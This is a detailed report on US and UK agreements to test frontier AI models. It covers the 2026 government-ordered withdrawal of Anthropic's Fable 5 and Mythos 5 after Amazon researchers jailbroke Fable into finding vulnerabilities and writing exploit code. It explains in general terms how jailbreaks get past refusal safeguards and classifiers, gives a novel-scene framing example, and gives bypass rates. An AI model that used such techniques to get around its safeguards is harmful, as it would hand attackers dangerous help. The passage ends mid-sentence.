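# Agreements between governments and AI developers to test frontier models

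## What are these arrangements, and who takes part in them?

Since 2024 the American and British governments have made agreements with individual AI companies that let government scientists test the companies' most capable models, often before the public can use them. Each agreement is a bilateral arrangement, which sets terms for testing between one government and one developer. "Bilateral arrangement" also covers a common text that officials write and developers join one by one, the form the White House chose in the summer of 2026. Developers enter all of these arrangements voluntarily.

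The agreements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. In April 2026, these included Claude Mythos, from the San Francisco company Anthropic. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that British government testers examined it that month and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Newer models overtake each frontier model within months.

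### The vocabulary of testing

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network, even though customers may never ask it to. If they run the same test three weeks before launch, while the developer can still change or delay the model, it is also a pre-deployment evaluation.

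Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Because of them, a commercial chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a technique for getting an answer anyway, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

Refusals are a nuisance for anyone trying to measure ability. A model that declines to write attack code may be perfectly able to write it, and a tester who scores the refusal as a failure has measured the safeguards instead. Developers therefore often give the American testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's measurement institute, and CAISI is its centre for testing AI models.)

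Even without safeguards, a model may not perform at its best on the first attempt. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance. For example, a model that fails to break into the simulated network on one try may succeed with better software tools and twenty tries.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes subject to review or extra protection. One example is the ability to break into a small company's network without human help. A government that adopted this threshold would look closely at every model that reached it and leave the rest alone.

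### What each side wants

Officials want to learn what a model can do before criminals and hostile states find out. If a new model can discover unknown flaws in hospital software, a few weeks' notice gives the people who run that software a chance to repair it. NIST also expects the agreements to give the American government a clearer picture of where the international AI race stands. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so developers do hand their models over. But the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were, or whether any company changed a product because of them.

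The first benefit to developers is expert help. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, describes its team in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The team includes specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool or subvert AI systems, and looks for holes in a model's safeguards so that the company can close them. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave the team non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this work, which suggests they found the help worth having.

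Developers also gain some credibility. A company has an obvious interest in finding its own model safe, so a government test should carry more weight with customers and legislators, provided they hear about it.

Agreements can also give developers predictability. A developer that knows in advance what officials will test, and for how long, can plan a launch. This became much more valuable in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released. Shortly before a White House meeting with developers that August, five Democratic senators wrote that companies needed clear and transparent rules instead of shifting instructions (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

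*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about the models could attract attackers.

### The public bodies

The main American tester is a small centre inside NIST that has had three names since 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its October 2023 executive order on AI. Its task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

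President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also directed it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, to look for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in foreign models, and to resist foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

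Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's article has held up well on testing, since CAISI went on to sign agreements with more developers and evaluate more models. Carvao has the better case on priorities, because the focus areas that CAISI's chief of staff presented in March 2026 did not include safety, the institute's original subject. The slides, published by NIST (2026), listed the spread of AI through the US economy, American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

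CAISI took its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, around the time Trump instructed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The mission on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

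The centre has few resources for its workload. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how particular models perform, and Congress began asking why in August. It still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

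In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to a White House office. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently begun reporting informally to that office.

The National Security Agency (NSA), a much larger American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, became involved in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives it a central role. The NSA's director sets the threshold of hacking ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests. The Commerce Department is consulted on the design of the process, but it is not among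 the offices named for consultation on the threshold. This nominally leaves CAISSI with the unclassified evaluations, but the division is less clear in practice because the centre's own agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too originally had "Safety" in its name. The government changed the name in February 2025, when it made a deal with Anthropic, and the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a shift of focus, according to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025).

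The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, which have to ask developers for access, the Commission can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it.

### The developers

NIST has announced agreements with five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models), Microsoft, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The first three also have memoranda with the British government. The White House involved more companies in its own framework, and Gao counts more than ten at the August meeting, including Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia.

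These companies want different things from government. According to Gao, Anthropic favours compulsory testing and would let officials block a dangerous release. OpenAI wants Congress to pass one national standard that overrides state laws. Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models and defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These differences probably help explain why officials started with separate agreements.

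### How the arrangements developed

- July 2023: Seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promise the Biden administration that outside experts as well as their own staff will test their models before release.
- November 2023: Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issue a declaration on AI safety, with 28 signatories by the count of the trade publication MeriTalk.
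- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute signs the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release.
- February to December 2025: The British government concludes memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in that order.
- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier partnerships to suit the Trump administration's priorities.
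- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework giving officials up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before it goes to other trusted partners, the organisations that get a model ahead of the general public.
- August 2026: The White House completes the framework, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes as an invitation to developers to have their models' offensive cyber abilities assessed.
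- September 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The 2023 promises introduced the idea of outside testing before release but left open who would do it. The new government institutes took on that role, and NIST presented the agreements of August 2024 as building on those promises. The later steps are harder to assess from outside. More than a month after the August framework was complete, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The September accord only marginally belongs in this category, since it mostly concerns companies' internal practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized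 its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### Procurement and agreements between states

Governments also buy AI, often from the companies whose models they test. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government is a customer in these agreements, whereas in a bilateral arrangement it tests models, including some it may never intend to buy.

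British officials have tried, on paper, to keep testing a company's models separate from buying its services. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) states that taking part neither helps nor harms the company in any competition for contracts. But it also has the parties exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer for Whitehall departments, and it lists security third, after public services and science. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists technical exchange with UK AISI last, after public services and infrastructure. A government that hopes for investment and services from a company has some reason to stay on good terms with it, despite the procurement clause.

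CAISI has openly linked its work to government purchasing in one case. According to a NIST news listing, it has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI models at the point of purchase. A company whose model does poorly there could presumably lose a sale.

Governments also make testing agreements with each other, which developers do not sign. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, following up on the Bletchley summit, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Britain and Australia signed a similar memorandum in May 2026 to share expertise on emerging risks and on testing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*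 (2026). These are working agreements between institutes, not treaties. They help institutes share expertise, but an institute still needs the company that built an unreleased model to give it access. Australia's institute, which was still being set up when the memorandum appeared, would presumably need its own agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI before it could test one of their unreleased models.

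## What does each side promise, and is any of it binding?

None of the published texts obliges a developer to hand over a model. The three British memoranda are, by their own terms, not legally binding, and the American executive order instructs officials, not companies. The US Commerce Department's agreements with five developers may be more binding, but their texts are unpublished, and outsiders know them mainly through press releases.

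### Memoranda, research agreements, contracts and regulations

If a developer promises a government's testers three weeks with its next model but gives them three days, the government's options depend on the kind of document that contains the promise.

If the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, the government can do very little when a developer doesn't keep to it. Officials could complain or stop cooperating in return. A memorandum records what two parties intend to do, usually in words chosen so that no court will enforce them. Memoranda are popular because they are quick to write and the parties don't have to agree in advance on the consequences of a missed deadline. But courts look at the wording, not just the title, so a document headed "memorandum" can turn out to be a contract.

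A research agreement sets out who supplies staff and data for joint work, who owns the results, and who may publish them. Only some are binding. American federal laboratories such as NIST can use the cooperative research and development agreement, a binding form that Congress created. It also protects a partner's trade secrets from public-records requests.

In a contract, each side gives something in return for what it gets, and both intend the agreement to be legally binding. Under a contract, the government in the example could sue, although it would struggle to put a price on 18 lost days of testing. A nondisclosure agreement is usually a contract, so a government and a developer can have a binding promise of secrecy and a non-binding promise of access.

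A regulation applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees. The agency that writes it needs authority from the legislature, and American agencies normally have to publish a draft and take comments before issuing one. A developer that cut required testing short could face a fine. The EU's AI Act is binding law of this general kind, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

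An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president power over them.

### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were memoranda. According to NIST, each one "establishes the framework" for the government's institute to receive major new models before and after release. That wording could mean that the company must provide every model, or only that there is a procedure for when it is willing to. The companies also agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing risks. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

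NIST announced these terms in August 2024 but did not publish the memoranda. The announcement gives no end date and no consequence for breach. It also does not address confidentiality, including how much American testers could tell their British colleagues about an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or their results.

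The original terms lasted less than two years. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the changes.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST says they let the government evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and carry out "targeted research". In return, the government mostly gives the developer information about what CAISI found. Any changes to the product are voluntary, so a company could learn of a serious flaw and launch anyway without breaking the agreement.

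A developer that signs with CAISI may also be giving other agencies access to its model. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. The Commerce Department had meant CAISI to be the industry's main point of contact, which would have spared companies from dealing with each agency separately. But in June 2026, Trump gave other agencies the lead in designing a new testing process.

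NIST adds that officials drafted the agreements flexibly, to keep up with advances in AI. This is sensible when the models change every few months, but it also makes a breach harder to identify. NIST calls the 2026 documents "agreements" and the earlier ones memoranda, though the change in wording may not matter. As in 2024, the announcement contains no end date, confidentiality terms or remedy for a breach. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

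### The British memoranda

Britain has published the full text of its memoranda with the three developers, and they contain surprisingly little about testing.

The earliest is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which UK AISI belongs. Peter Kyle, then the minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. It does not promise access to any model. DSIT and Anthropic are to "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's existing partnership with UK AISI. Anthropic's data on how people use its models is also to inform British policy. The government undertakes to put public needs, privacy and trust first when it explores AI services for citizens. If UK AISI has any right to test Anthropic's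 models, it must come from the older partnership.

The memorandum with OpenAI, published that July, is even looser. OpenAI and the UK government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks, but every specific step follows the words "may include", so OpenAI could take none of them and still comply. The steps are a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, work on safeguards, and spreading knowledge of model capabilities across government.

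Google DeepMind's commitment, from December 2025, is the firmest of the three. The company is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. But the memorandum doesn't define "priority" or specify that access will come before release. Google DeepMind could reasonably argue that it had complied if it gave the institute a model on launch day, ahead of other outside researchers.

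It is also the only one of the three memoranda with a fixed term, which runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. The UK government makes no financial commitment under it, and neither side has to enter any commercial deal. The data clause requires both parties to follow privacy law and to make a separate agreement before processing personal data. None of the three memoranda has a clause protecting model details or test results. Those rules are presumably in other documents, since all three leave binding agreements unaffected. None of them sets a consequence for breach, because all three are voluntary and non-binding.

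UK AISI signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind at the same time. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas, joint publications, and two initial research subjects: the effect of AI on the economy, and monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted aims. The institute says this builds on two years of collaboration that included testing frontier models.

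UK AISI was getting models to test before the memoranda existed, which makes the memoranda's vagueness less worrying than it looks. It also means that access depends on a working relationship, which a new chief executive or minister could end without breaking any law.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to build a new process. Section 3 puts three of them in charge: the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the director of NIST, among others. Section 3(a) covers the classified tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model. Section 3(b) describes what developers would be able to do.

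Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The section describes no way for officials to start this process if the developer doesn't ask. But a developer may need to ask. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet them.

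Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not specify what those rules must contain, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine them carefully before opting in.

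Press accounts often describe the 30 days as running up to public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The difference from the order's wording matters whenever a developer releases a model in stages. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government access could begin on 1 September under the order's wording. If the period ran to public release, it would begin on 2 October, after the banks and hospitals already had the model.

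Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still be within the terms. Section 3 has no provision for an alarming finding on the twenty-ninth day. It gives no one the power to extend the review and does not require the developer to wait for the results.

Under section 3(b)(iii), the government and the developer "collaborate" to select the trusted partners that will get the model early. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. For example, a water company could use the model to find and fix holes in its own systems before criminals had the same tool. The order doesn't settle who decides if the two sides disagree about a partner. Early access is worth money, and Ropes & Gray expected that the process could create a tier of favoured companies.

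Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises officials to create a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This doesn't remove powers officials hold under other laws, including any power to compel developers, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those.

Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. If testers kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue on the basis of the order and would have to rely on a separate contract or other law. Federal law protects a developer's trade secrets better than its launch date, because a federal employee who discloses those secrets without authority commits a crime.

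### How the August framework is reported to work

The White House has not published the framework that officials based on section 3, so the details below come from journalists' sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then presented the final version to a larger group of companies on 4 August.

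*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at that meeting agreed to the arrangement. It is hard to tell what their agreement commits them to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, and that by September the companies were essentially working from memory. Spoken agreement to a document that nobody could take home would be a weak basis for a lawsuit by either side.

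Axios' *Scoop*, published that August, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A developer can submit a closed model (one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, can't be downloaded) if it is state of the art and poses national security risks. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible. The government then has up to 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The reports mention a "pre-release" period but don't specify which release, so it is unclear whether the final framework kept the order's wording on partners.

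Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant, because testers examine almost the same product that customers will get. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw three weeks before launch has less time to fix it than one that learns of it halfway through training.

Various officials, rather than a single office, carry out the review. In September, Axios' sources still could not say how a company was supposed to approach the government or who would examine its model. A White House official replied that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

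The order names the NSA, CISA and the Treasury as leads. CAISSI also has a role, according to Reuters, which relayed a report that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. Three CAISSI officials were due to move to the White House and report to the two men, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason for the move. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. A developer submitting a model that autumn could plausibly have contacted any of these offices.

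It is also unclear how the framework fits with the Commerce Department's agreements. Five developers had already arranged for CAISI to see their models before release, and the order doesn't mention those arrangements. Microsoft, for instance, could end up giving the government the same model twice, under different rules.

### What makes a voluntary promise costly to break?

Developers were submitting models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and that Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch. If no court could have forced the developers to do this, they must have had some other reason.

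One reason is government business. The order has no penalty for staying out, but companies that do so may be at a disadvantage when they seek federal contracts or a place among the trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The government has already shut out one developer. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Within two months, though, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. The threat of exclusion is weaker when the government badly wants the product. Britain's memoranda are not supposed to affect procurement, so on paper it has given up this means of pressure.

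Companies also have reputational reasons to take part. The framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Ropes & Gray expected the pressure to grow as more companies joined, because widely adopted voluntary rules tend to become the standard expected of a careful company. After an accident, a developer that had skipped the tests might have to explain in court why its competitors had not. But a company that stays out isn't necessarily careless. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the August briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework.

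Public pressure is weaker still, because customers cannot tell when an unpublished promise is broken. Publishing a promise helps only if somebody checks that it is kept. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments in Trump's September accord with six developers as "morally binding", but the accord came with no stated plan for monitoring them, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

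Consumer protection law could make some promises legally risky to break. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could bring a case if a developer falsely advertised that government scientists had tested a model before release. It would be much harder to use this law against a developer that broke a private promise to CAISI and had never mentioned it in public. The law therefore gives companies a small incentive to say little about government testing.

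Export controls are the strongest of these pressures because they come from statute and don't depend on an agreement with the developer. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government used them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. No account of the framework includes a power to block a release, which a licensing authority would have. On the reported terms, then, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went too far when he told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". But any developer considering declining a review now knows what happened to Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress look at how the episode affects companies' compliance.

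## What happened when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a released model?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for one of them, Fable 5. Officials treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, Anthropic thought it was minor, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide who was right. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

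### From release to shutdown

Trust was already low before the release. That spring, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive its Mythos model. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relayed in *The week that changed AI* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off the customer without any such threat.

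On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations to look for flaws in their own software.

Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak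 Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic also warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

The two sides disagree about whether the government consented to the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who made a weaker claim, that Anthropic notified officials several times and they didn't object. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. It is hard to see how, since the order was a week old, its tests were voluntary, and officials had not yet designed them.

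Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers were testing Fable that week. When they found the jailbreak, Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

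On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. At 1 p.m. someone from the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

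The order about foreigners also cut off Americans because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick seems to have intended the result. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

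In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground". Congress and the Commerce Department did not design these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so those arguments were not tested in court.

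### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic described a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but didn't mention the exploit code. It disclosed the code on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company may not have had all the evidence on 12 June, but the omission matters because code that exploits a flaw is closer to an attack than a description of the flaw is.

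Anthropic mainly argued that jailbreaking Fable gave attackers nothing new, because they could get the same results from weaker models. It gave several of those models the same problems, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration. The eight it named included the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

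Anthropic had a stake in the results of its own tests, but several outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research.

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted more than 100 signatures. The signers argued that models like this one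 were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders. It isn't clear how many signers had read Amazon's report.

Stamos added that Fable could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, which helps both attackers and defenders. Only the Mythos models, he said, could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks that run without human help. Amazon did not claim to have produced such an attack with Fable.

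Officials offered little public evidence in response. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear that someone had to deal with the problem, but Axios reported no results. Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accusing the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

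A better argument for the government's position starts from Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. If outside researchers could get past those safeguards within two days, the next people to do so might obtain something more dangerous. Officials also told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, so a jailbreak of Fable could in principle expose more dangerous abilities than a jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

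Anthropic's answer depends on how its classifiers work. These smaller AI systems monitor each conversation and stop the main model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, and it gave Fable a wider margin than any before. A jailbreak can therefore get Fable to answer a blocked request without producing anything harmful. Anthropic says this is true of all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June.

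That is persuasive for the vulnerabilities but less so for the exploit code. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable's classifiers should stop, which includes exploit development among the high-risk uses. The company can reply that any model could have written this particular exploit. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Officials had good reason to ask what else might get through, but Amazon's report didn't show that anything else had.

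### The talks and the settlement

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first round of talks had ended by Tuesday, with the controls still in place and no agreement on what to do next. A more promising idea emerged on Thursday 18 June, when, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026), the two sides were working on a framework to judge the severity of security flaws in new models and guide any government intervention.

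The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic came to the technical talks in Washington wanting to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. According to the official, CAISI and the National Security Agency judged those changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. This account comes from one side, and the official didn't explain what the first changes had failed to fix.

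Anthropic's account is more favorable. It says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still fail against a particular technique. But if CAISI did rate the original safeguards that highly, the government had shut down a product whose safeguards its own testers considered strong.

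Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter dated Friday 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic release it to certain trusted partners, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but jailbreaks are mainly a worry when strangers use a model, and officials knew who would be using this one.

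The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

The main change to Fable was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed.) When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8.

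The figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable would resist a different one. Repeated attempts could also succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

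The fix made the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that when its author asked Fable to help him find recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier intervened and switched him to Opus 4.8.

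Anthropic also made four promises to the government when it announced Fable's return:

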